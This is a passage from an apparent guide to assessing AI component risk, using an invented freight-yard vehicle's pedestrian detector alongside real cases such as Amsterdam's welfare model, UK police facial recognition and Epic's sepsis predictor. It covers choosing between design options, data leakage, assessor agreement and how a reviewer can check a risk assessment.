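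If nobody can give a defensible range, the team can start from the worst case. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which assesses the tests used to compare AI models, gives every failure mode an initial likelihood of 1 and lowers it only for precautions that a test's developers have taken. This discourages optimistic scores that lack evidence, but it also ties all unstudied risks at the top of the list.

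### Weighted totals and separate limits

Some organisations combine everything into one trustworthiness score. Suppose the yard's operator compares two detectors this way, with each characteristic scored out of 100.

| Characteristic | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 30% | 95 | 72 |
| Security | 20% | 90 | 72 |
| Fairness | 20% | 10 | 72 |
| Transparency | 15% | 90 | 72 |
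| Privacy | 15% | 90 | 72 |
| Weighted total | | 75.5 | 72 |

Detector A wins, although it scores 10 for fairness because it often fails to mark wheelchair users. With these weights, ten extra points for reliability make up for losing 15 for fairness, which would be hard to justify to a wheelchair user. Multiplying the scores, with the weights as exponents, penalizes weaknesses more than adding them does. A then drops to 59 and B stays at 72. But if A's fairness score were 30, it would win again with 73.

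AI_TAF's impact rating has the same weakness, because the assessor averages a threat's effects on the different characteristics. A threat that could kill someone might rate 5 for safety and 1 for each of four other characteristics, which gives an average impact of 1.8.

The alternative is to set a separate limit for each characteristic and not calculate a total. In this invented record for the yard vehicle, the team set every limit before testing.

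| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 0.1% of people overall | Estimate 0.094%, upper confidence bound above 0.1% | Not shown |
| Misses at most 0.1% of wheelchair users in night rain | 14 of 200 missed | Failed |
| No printed pattern from an agreed set hides a person for a second or more | 3 of 40 patterns did | Failed |
| Outside engineer identifies the model version from the logs | 10 of 10 trials | Met |

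With a separate limit for each requirement, good logs can't compensate for missed wheelchair users, and the team can tell a requirement it has failed from one it hasn't tested enough. But this method is somewhat rigid. A detector that narrowly misses one limit fails, even if most people would prefer it to one that passes by barely meeting them all. The limits are also judgements, so the team should record who chose them and why.

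Separate limits don't determine which failure to repair first. For failures that lead to the same kind of harm, the team can compare expected injuries. For the rest, somebody has to choose openly and give reasons. Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list, even a correctly ranked one, can miss the best combination of measures when their effects are correlated. For example, brighter lamps and a thermal camera might both top the yard's list because each would prevent most of the misses in night rain. A team that bought both would pay twice for much the same improvement.

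## Using the estimates to choose a design

The yard vehicle's detector misses an estimated 0.094% of people, just under its limit of 0.1%, and most of the misses happen in night rain. The team therefore has good reason to change the design, probably starting with how it handles night rain. Each option reduces some risks and creates others, so the team has to estimate both to judge whether a change is an improvement.

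### Doing without the learned component

A team should consider leaving out the learned component when the error limit is too low to test, or when the component performs no better than what it would replace. The yard's operator could fence off the walkways, or fit a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object in its path. The scanner doesn't have to tell a person from a pallet, so the team has no learned behaviour to estimate. But a vehicle that stops for every loose sheet of plastic will annoy the staff, who may switch the scanner off.

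Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a learned component that Amsterdam abandoned after a trial. It scored welfare applicants on 15 characteristics to decide whose applications needed investigation, and it was trained on 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 the city found that the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Developers then changed how much weight each group's past errors carried in training. After that, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

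In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more applicants and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. It was now also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for the pilot, stopped it that November, after the city had spent roughly half a million euros.

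Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The pilot justified rejecting the model, but not leaving the old process unchanged. A team that drops a component should measure the remaining process in the same way.

### Narrowing the operating domain

Restricting use works best when one condition accounts for much of the risk and little of the work. In the yard, night rain makes up 2% of encounters and 64% of misses. If the operator bars the vehicle from running in night rain, the miss rate falls to

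(0.00018 + 0.00016) / 0.98 ≈ 0.00035.

Either the driverless vehicle or a human driver has to move the trailers on rainy nights. With a miss rate of 0.03, the driverless vehicle would seriously injure someone about once in 3,300 hours of night rain. Human drivers in comparable yards seriously injured someone once in 50,000 hours across all conditions. They would have to be more than 15 times as dangerous in night rain as they are overall for the driverless vehicle to be safer.

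If the vehicle's sensors fail to stop it in a tenth of encounters in night rain, the miss rate is 0.00041 instead of 0.00035.

A narrow domain can limit how much a system can be used. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the southern United States, stated in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that they would operate only where it had validated their performance. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reports that the first software release covered only the route from Dallas to Houston, and that later ones added night driving and El Paso. According to Aurora (2026), bad weather constrained its Texas operations roughly 40% of the time in 2025. The company has since validated the lorries for rain, fog and heavy wind.

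Such losses pressure a company to widen the domain, and evidence from the old domain may not apply to the new one. Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 without a collision attributed to its system. If the miles were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such collisions would be about one per 83,000 miles. But Aurora announced the weather validation only in February, so these miles are probably mostly evidence about fair weather.

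### Collecting data where the risk lies

If the team wants to keep running in night rain, it can collect more training images there. Suppose this cuts the miss rate in night rain from 0.03 to 0.01. The overall rate becomes

0.00018 + 0.00016 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00054.

Daytime makes up 90% of encounters, but cutting the daytime miss rate by the same two thirds would lower the overall rate only to 0.00082. A developer who collected images in proportion to use would therefore spend most of the budget on daytime images, which reduce the overall miss rate least.

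As with any retraining, the detector may get worse in other conditions. If the daytime miss rate rose from 0.0002 to about 0.00064, the whole gain would disappear. In 3,000 daytime encounters, that would mean about two misses instead of fewer than one, a difference the team could easily overlook.

Fixing bias against one group can also leave other groups unfairly treated. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that reweighting by nationality wouldn't guarantee fair treatment for groups such as women with a migration background. Journalists who analysed the pilot later found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city hadn't checked.

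### Changing the model or its threshold

The printed patterns that hid people in the yard's tests are a reason to consider adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Dong and colleagues trained a small ground vehicle's detector to recognise five kinds of traffic sign, with and without this method. They measured mean average precision, a score that rises with objects found and falls with false detections, up to a maximum of 1. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.98 to about 0.81.

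In the paper's other image tests, the same method reduced the estimated chance of an error. But the paper warns that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy may make the ground vehicle's detector less reliable overall.

Some newer methods improve robustness with less loss of accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognise places in photographs. Ordinary adversarial training made neither model more robust without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images by more than five percentage points. With a new method, the models lost no more than five points and got 47% and 55% of the attacked images right. Ordinary adversarial training eventually reached 56% and 58%, but the models lost roughly three times as much accuracy on unaltered images.

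These results don't apply directly to the yard. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet, an object detector designed to resist attacks, scores at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that training a detector against one kind of attack may not protect it against others.

The yard team can calculate when adversarial training would reduce total misses. Suppose it halves the number of people hidden by printed patterns but doubles the ordinary miss rate to 0.00188. Total misses then fall only if a working pattern appears in more than about one encounter in 530. If patterned jackets are rarer than that, the training would cause more injuries than it prevents.

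Changing the threshold takes less work, because the model stays the same and only the confidence required for a mark changes. A lower threshold in the yard would mean fewer missed people and more needless stops. Finding an acceptable balance can be hard even when the numbers are clear. British police use facial recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people, and people aged 40 and under.

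The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The two percentages don't show who was right, because a potential match may be the wrong person. Judging that would require counting how many correct matches the higher threshold removed.

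Whether to raise or lower the threshold can also depend on the measure of fairness. The police chiefs raised it to reduce bias in wrong matches. For live facial recognition, Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) explains that a lower threshold may reduce bias in correct identifications, though it raises the risk of false ones.

### Adding an independent safeguard

The bumper is the strongest evidence for this option in the yard. If the operator removed it to save money, the error limit would tighten from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the detector would have to get through 299,572 test encounters without a miss, instead of 2,995. The current detector would miss 94 times as many people as the new limit allows.

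The team could instead add a thermal camera and stop the vehicle when either camera detects somebody. Suppose the thermal camera misses 10% of the people the main camera misses in most conditions, but 50% of them in night rain. The combined miss rate is

0.1 × 0.00034 + 0.5 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.00033.

An engineer who assumed 10% everywhere would expect 0.000094, less than a third of the true figure. So the team has to test both cameras and the bumper together. A second camera also adds false alarms and maintenance, and may make developers less careful about the first.

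### Abstaining and handing over

A component abstains when it withholds an answer and the system falls back on something safer. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Software calculates a confidence score for whether the car is on a suitable road. If the score falls below 0.80, the system alerts the driver and slows the car. If testing shows more than, say, one undesired event per million kilometres, the engineers raise the threshold to 0.85 or improve the sensing, then test again.

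A higher threshold reduces risk only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In their scenario, the software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, possibly with a confidence of 0.95. Their requirements also set two very different limits, since the software must be right at least 99% of the time and wrong at most once in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 errors.

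The fallback has to be safe too. The yard vehicle can stop almost anywhere, and Aurora's lorries can clean a dirty sensor and pull over if that doesn't help. But a car that hands control to a driver who is looking at a phone may be no safer after the handover.

For the customer service assistant, the team needs to know how many of the wrong answers are among those it hands over. Suppose the assistant would get 16 of 4,000 refund questions wrong and passes the 400 it is least confident about to staff. If those 400 include half of the wrong answers, the handover removes eight of the assistant's errors and leaves eight. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the handover removes fewer than two on average. Staff also make mistakes, and if they get 2% of the 400 questions wrong, they add eight errors, which brings the total back to 16 even in the first case.

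### Adding human review

Having a reviewer check outputs before anyone acts on them suits decisions that can wait. It can't work for braking in the yard, because the vehicle travels about 4 metres a second. The relevant estimate is the share of real errors that reviewers catch under a normal workload. Reading all 4,000 refund answers would take 67 hours a month at a minute each, and with only one answer in 250 wrong, the reader's attention would probably drift.

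British police officers must inspect the system's results themselves and seek other evidence before acting, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, an official summary of its tests. This review should reduce the number of wrong leads, but it won't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. At certain settings, the system produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. If officers wrongly accepted 1% of false matches in both groups, Black women would still face almost 100 times as many wrong leads per search.

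### Comparing designs for the yard

The table uses the invented figures above and 5,000 operating hours a year. The last column shows how likely each design is to complete its required test without a miss. The test has 299,572 encounters for the design without a bumper and 2,995 for the others.

| Design | Miss rate | Error limit | Expected serious injuries per vehicle | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
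| Current | 0.00094 | 0.001 | One in 21 years | 6% |
| More training for night rain | 0.00054 | 0.001 | One in 37 years | 20% |
| No operation in night rain | 0.00035 | 0.001 | One in 58 years | 35% |
| Thermal camera added | 0.00033 | 0.001 | One in 60 years | 37% |
| Thermal camera, no operation in night rain | 0.000035 | 0.001 | One in about 580 years | 90% |
| Current, without the bumper | 0.00094 | 0.00001 | Nearly five a year | Almost 0% |

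The combined design is much better than either of its parts because the thermal camera is weakest in night rain, when the vehicle no longer runs. The 580 years isn't a literal prediction, though, because the fault tree left out brake failures. They seemed very rare, but now that missed people would cause so few injuries, brake failures could easily cause more.

Averages also hide the miss rate on dry nights. The current detector misses 0.2% of people in those conditions, which is twice the limit if the team applies 0.1% to each condition. Barring operation in rain at night wouldn't change that rate, but adding the thermal camera would reduce it to 0.02%. The thermal camera might also detect people the main camera misses because of patterns on their jackets, since a printed pattern hardly changes body heat. The team would have to repeat the pattern tests with both cameras to find out.

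A sensible plan is to bar operation in night rain immediately and add the thermal camera before release. The team can keep collecting images in night rain and reconsider the restriction once it has a detector that meets the limit in those conditions.

### Testing further or redesigning

More testing makes an estimate more precise without making the component safer. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.001. If the true rate is 0.00094, the team needs about 1.7 million random encounters, or nearly 170 years of driving by one vehicle. At 0.00054 it needs about 23,000 encounters, and at 0.00035 about 10,500, which takes roughly a year. Redesigning the system first is therefore the faster way to get approval.

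The team should test further when the estimate is well below the limit but the sample is too small to confirm it. It should redesign when the estimate is close to the limit, or when even the lower end of the interval is above the limit. For wheelchair users in the staged night-rain test, the lower end was 40 times the limit, so a larger test would only confirm the failure.

Amsterdam's team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine Smart Check. A longer pilot could have given a more precise estimate for one version, but each refined version would have needed a new estimate. Mistakes during the pilot might also have harmed real applicants.

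Pausing use of a system is safer while the evidence about it is in dispute. Essex Police did this when one evaluation of its live facial recognition found potential bias and another found no statistically significant bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* quotes the force as saying that it paused deployments, worked with the supplier on the software and sought a further assessment. It then revised its procedures and prepared to resume. A team should decide in advance how it will combine conflicting evaluations, because otherwise it could keep commissioning them until one is favourable.

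### Recording and accepting the residual risk

Once the team has chosen its safeguards, it writes down the risk that remains. An invented entry for the yard might read:

> We chose detector version 7 with a thermal camera for the first yard, with no operation in night rain. It had no misses in 2,995 encounters, so its miss rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means at most one serious injury in 20 years, provided the bumper fails in no more than 1% of the encounters both cameras miss. Only 245 of the encounters were on dry nights, so the data only support a limit of 1.2% for dry nights. We have not yet tested this version with wheelchair users. We rejected operating in night rain after retraining because the expected miss rate is still 1%. This decision is valid for 12 months or until a listed change.

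The gaps matter more than the headline figure, because anyone who signs this entry accepts that nobody has shown the vehicle to be safe enough on dry nights or for wheelchair users. The operator may prefer to stage those encounters before signing, or to run the vehicle only by day until somebody has shown this.

The person who signs the record should have the authority to stop the vehicle and the budget to fix it. In the yard, this would be a senior manager at the operator. The vehicle maker would answer separately for the design. The component team supplies the estimate but shouldn't accept the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. Workers on foot bear most of the risk, so the operator should show them or their representatives the record before anyone signs it.

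Regulators may also need to see the record of a decision to accept a risk, because a record kept inside the organisation doesn't protect anyone outside it if the decision is bad. Police chiefs had known about the bias in their facial recognition system for more than a year when Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

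### Changes that reopen the estimate

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. Some changes affect how often the component fails, while others affect how much harm a failure does or how low the error limit has to be.

| Change | Why the old estimate may be wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Retraining can cause errors in any condition | The full test, by condition and group |
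| New model from a supplier | Failures and the accuracy of the grader may both change | The full test, with newly graded answers |
| New prompt | An instruction about refunds can alter other answers | Questions on the edited topic and a sample of the rest |
| New tool | An assistant that could only give advice can now pay money | The hazard analysis, error limit and attack tests |
| New site | The mix of conditions changes, and new ones may appear | The operational profile, and tests of unfamiliar conditions |
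| Higher speed or a different bumper | The detector is the same, but each miss may be more dangerous | The fault tree, error limit and stopping-distance tests |

The EU's AI Act uses a narrower trigger for reassessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines when a changed system still counts as the same one under the Act. A change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment.

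Ferrario's example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements that define its trustworthiness, and the level at which it meets them. By this test, the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes.

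This is more informative than comparing accuracy alone, but the third condition is hard to apply. Ferrario measures the level with a function that combines all the requirements, so better accuracy could hide worse fairness. Read strictly, the condition would also make every improved version count as a new system. A team can avoid both problems by checking each requirement against its own limit.

A change can also make the test results out of date without legally counting as a substantial modification. Suppose the yard vehicle's maker plans in advance to retrain the detector every three months. The retraining might not count as such a modification, but the 2,995 encounters were with the old version. The plan should therefore state which tests each new version must pass before it is used in the yard. For road vehicles, Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI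 system to be approved again before it returns to operation.

For risk estimation, evidence about a detector in one yard doesn't necessarily apply to a copy running the same software in a second yard, because conditions there are different. Ferrario finds that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two systems in use at the same time are the same.

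## Checking whether the assessment can be believed

The yard team's record contains a bound on the miss rate, the reasons for the design and a list of gaps. A reviewer has to decide how far to believe it, usually within a few days and without repeating the tests. Past comparisons of developers' estimates with later results are a good guide to where mistakes are likely.

### Estimates and later performance

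Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, because they record what happened to each patient whether or not a model gave a warning. The best-known case is a model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, where guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged a third of the stays that involved sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

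Epic and the researchers partly measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who thought Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses this input can score well on old records without giving the doctor new information.

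Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 roughly held this time. The first version, still running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, so even the 0.63 from 2021 partly reflected the one hospital and one method used to measure it.

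Most alerts were still wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% also overstates the share of cases caught, because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. At Michigan these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 0.699 × 60% = 42% of the total.

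Live use can also distort the comparison. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so a false alert could help cause a patient to be wrongly counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

Three hospitals near Boston avoided this problem by running the second version without showing its scores to clinical teams. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. Counting each stay once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

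The first method used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The 0.62 may be unusually low, since the hospitals hadn't adapted the model to their own patients. The four health systems in the other study got 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged individual predictions over a four-hour horizon. Still, a reviewer should always ask what counts as one case. In the yard, a case could be an image or a whole encounter, and the two give very different miss rates.

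*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures with outside tests of several models, including the first sepsis model.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
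| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The sepsis result is the clearest because all 11 sites scored below Epic's range. Patel and colleagues also list the readmission model as falling short, but that evidence is weak. Its pooled interval ends at 0.73, where Epic's begins, and the pooled studies include one of cancer patients and one of outpatients on antibiotics. At three general hospitals around Duke University, the model scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76. Patel and colleagues leave the missed-appointments model off their list of failures even though its gap is among the largest, apparently because Epic published no interval for it. Developers shouldn't look better in a comparison because they reported less.

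All these models come from one company and rank patients by risk, so a reviewer can't use the results to decide how far to discount a miss rate for a camera. But the results do show that the gap can range from negligible to very large. Amsterdam's welfare model failed in a similar way to the first sepsis model. It beat caseworkers in internal tests but not on live applications.

After release, the yard's operator can check the team's estimate of 0.0035% for itself. With no operation in night rain, about 9,800 people a year enter the vehicle's path. If the design only just meets its limit, it will miss about ten of them a year. If the estimate is right, it will miss one about every three years. The operator should log every time the bumper stops the vehicle when neither camera has detected anyone. If the estimate is right, the chance of three such stops in the first year is less than 1%. A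 year without any is weaker evidence, because a missed person may step aside before the bumper touches them.

### What teams test in practice

Many hospitals install such prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. A survey by Lewis and colleagues gives some idea of what component developers test. In August and September 2025, 22 invited practitioners from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial company listed the properties they test or should test. Accuracy and closely related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and inference quality, latency and bias about 6% each. Most other properties came up only once, like privacy, or twice, like fairness and drift.

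A sample this small can show that some experienced people don't think of privacy when asked what they test, but not how common that is. Even if the 22 people had been chosen at random, a property named by one of them could be one that anywhere from 0.1% to 23% of practitioners would name. The sample wasn't random. The question also asked what people "do (or should)" test, so an answer may describe an intention. People also tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so they might not mention a privacy test that their team runs every month.

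Some respondents may have left properties out because they saw little point in testing them. When the survey asked about each property in turn, importance ratings were most mixed for the responsible AI group, which includes fairness and risks to health and safety. Respondents considered resistance to malicious use the hardest property to test.

In interviews from 2021, Lu and colleagues found that teams often left out ethical requirements or stated them as general aims that nobody could verify. A reviewer who reads that a product "treats all users fairly" should ask which groups this covers, how fairness is measured and what limit applies.

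### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's test results benefit from information or patterns that it won't have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that found leakage, affecting 294 papers. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives 329 papers from 20 reviews, and people still quote both numbers. By May 2024, the list on the survey's Princeton University page had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the researchers looked for reviews that had found errors. They consider their count a lower bound because most of the reviews examined the papers' text but not their code.

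Their own case study was on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Every such paper they examined failed to reproduce because of leakage, which nobody could have found by reading the papers. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

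The survey distinguishes eight types of leakage. The yard examples here are invented.

| Type | How it could happen in the yard |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The team reports the miss rate on its training images |
| Preparing all the data together | The team copies rare night images to balance the data, then splits it, so copies land on both sides |
| Choosing inputs with the test set | The team picks the camera channels that gave the best test result |
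| Duplicates | Two folders contain the same recording under different names |
| Inputs that give the answer away | The network also receives the vehicle's speed, which fell because a human driver had already seen the person |
| Training on the future | The team trains on December recordings and tests on October ones |
| Related cases | The same worker appears in the training and test images |
| Unrepresentative test data | Labellers discard images in which they can't tell whether there is a person |

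The speed example resembles the antibiotics in Epic's first model. The last type is easy to mistake for routine data cleaning. In one study of autism diagnosis, researchers excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made their model look better than it was.

Test cases related to the training data are probably the most common danger for the yard. A reviewer can look for them by splitting the results according to whether the person also appears in the training images. Suppose 80% of test encounters involve workers who do, and the detector misses 0.04% of them but 0.3% of other people, such as visiting lorry drivers. The overall miss rate is 0.092%, which is within the 0.1% limit, but the rate for the other people is three times the limit. A test of 3,000 encounters would contain about three misses, too few to reveal this difference, so the team should keep some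 people out of the training data from the start.

The buyer of a language model usually can't make this split, because the training data are unavailable. The best substitute is a set of new questions that the buyer writes and never publishes.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a form of 21 questions in which researchers must argue that each type of leakage is absent. They also note that product developers can try the model on a small scale in real use, which scientists usually can't do. In the yard, the safe way to do this is to let a person drive while the detector runs silently.

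### How far assessors agree

A reviewer's verdict is less credible if another competent reviewer would have reached a different one. There is little direct evidence on how often that happens when people independently assess the same AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The closest measure in Lewis and colleagues' work found moderate agreement among four colleagues about where one can test each property, but they were sorting definitions rather than judging a product.

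The sepsis studies show that two careful assessors can disagree even when both calculate correctly. They may define the outcome differently, or one may count hospital stays while the other counts predictions. Essex Police also received two evaluations of its facial recognition system that reached different conclusions about bias.

An organisation can measure agreement among its own assessors by having two of them judge the same requirements separately. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

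κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two assessors judge 50 requirements. Each finds 44 met and 6 not met, and they agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would have agreed about 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.88 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.43. Of the nine requirements that at least one assessor failed, both failed only three. They should discuss the other six before anyone averages their scores.

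### Five checks for a reviewer

The most productive check is often to follow one hazard from its first record to a test and then to a design change. The reviewer should choose the hazard, because the team will offer its best example. In the yard, the hazard analysis has an entry for crouching people in light between 20 and 50 lux. The team tested the final design on 2,995 encounters, 245 of them on dry nights. Suppose it recorded only light and rain for each encounter, not posture. Then nobody would know whether any of the 245 people was crouching, and the reviewer could not trace the hazard to a test. The team added a thermal camera because of night rain, and it may also detect crouching workers, but no test result supports that.

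The reviewer can quickly recompute the record's bounds. With no misses, three divided by 2,995 is 0.1%, and three divided by 245 is 1.2%, as the record states. It is harder to judge whether the encounters were independent. If they all involved the 50 people who work on foot in the yard, and results for the same person are modestly correlated (ρ = 0.1), the test provides only as much information as about 434 independent encounters, and the first bound rises from 0.1% to 0.7%.

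Recomputing will also turn up harmless slips. Wong and colleagues' 2026 paper gives 221,695 visits without sepsis in the text, but the figures for the four sites add up to 219,690, which also fits the total. Nothing else in the paper depends on the incorrect figure. A reviewer who finds such a slip should check which results use the number before drawing conclusions about the rest of the work.

To find out whether developers tuned the component on its test data, the reviewer can ask for a log of every run on that data, and ask who chose the confidence threshold and which recordings they used. If there is no log, it's safest to assume the data was reused and ask for a test on new data. The record refers to "detector version 7", so the reviewer can also ask whether the other six versions were run on the same test data, since every extra version tested is another chance to pass by luck.

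The reviewer can also ask which result would have stopped the release. For the yard, a good answer is a single miss in the 2,995 encounters, provided the team wrote this down before the test. If the team says it "would have looked into it", no result would have counted as a failure. The reviewer can then ask for an example of a result that did stop something.

The last check is whether the released version is the one that was tested. Engineers can compare cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anything in the file changes. The comparison should include the image preparation code, the threshold and the camera settings as well as the network. A version name isn't enough, because sites can tune the same version differently. The four health systems each tuned Epic's second version on their own records, whereas the Boston hospitals used it as supplied,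 and the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. Buyers can't hash a hosted language model, so they have to record the supplier's dated version and the full instructions, then repeat a fixed set of questions just before release.

These checks won't reveal a hazard that nobody recorded, or a harm that a risk matrix ranked too low. The reviewer needs some knowledge of the workplace to find these, and half a day in the yard may be more useful than rereading the file.

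### NIST's draft method

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for planning an evaluation and questioning its results. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October. An organisation follows four stages to design its own assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The draft contains no standard list of tests because AI systems and their uses vary too much.

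Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the stages. They are easy to apply to the yard:

1. "Articulate and organize": the operator states what it wants to know, such as whether the vehicle is safe for wheelchair users at night.
2. "Define and construct": the team decides what to measure and how. In NIST's terms, it chooses Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. An Event might be a staged crossing in the dark, and a Block might concern missed people.
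3. "Apply and measure": the team runs the tests.
4. "Synthesize and interrogate": the team works out what the results mean for the operator's decision, and what they leave open.

The fourth stage is the most relevant to a reviewer. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what it didn't test. According to Marks, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it) and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

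Because of this flexibility, a team can ask an easy question in the first stage, complete all four stages properly, and learn nothing about its largest risk. So the reviewer should compare the stated objectives with the hazard analysis before looking at any results.

### Independent review and access

An independent reviewer brings data the developer has never seen and may define failure in a way that suits the people affected, both of which mattered in Michigan. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new voluntary NIST programme that offers something similar. It tests models on hidden data in a sealed-off environment, to reduce the risk that test cases have leaked into training. Its first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good result would be evidence against memorisation, but not an estimate of the miss rate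 in a freight yard.

What a reviewer can find depends mostly on access.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The report only | Arithmetic, and whether each hazard has a test | Leakage, unreported failures, a swapped version |
| The running component | Performance on new cases | Overlap with the training data, earlier attempts at the test |
| Data, code and logs as well | Overlap, tuning on test data, version history | Wrong labels, until somebody relabels a sample |

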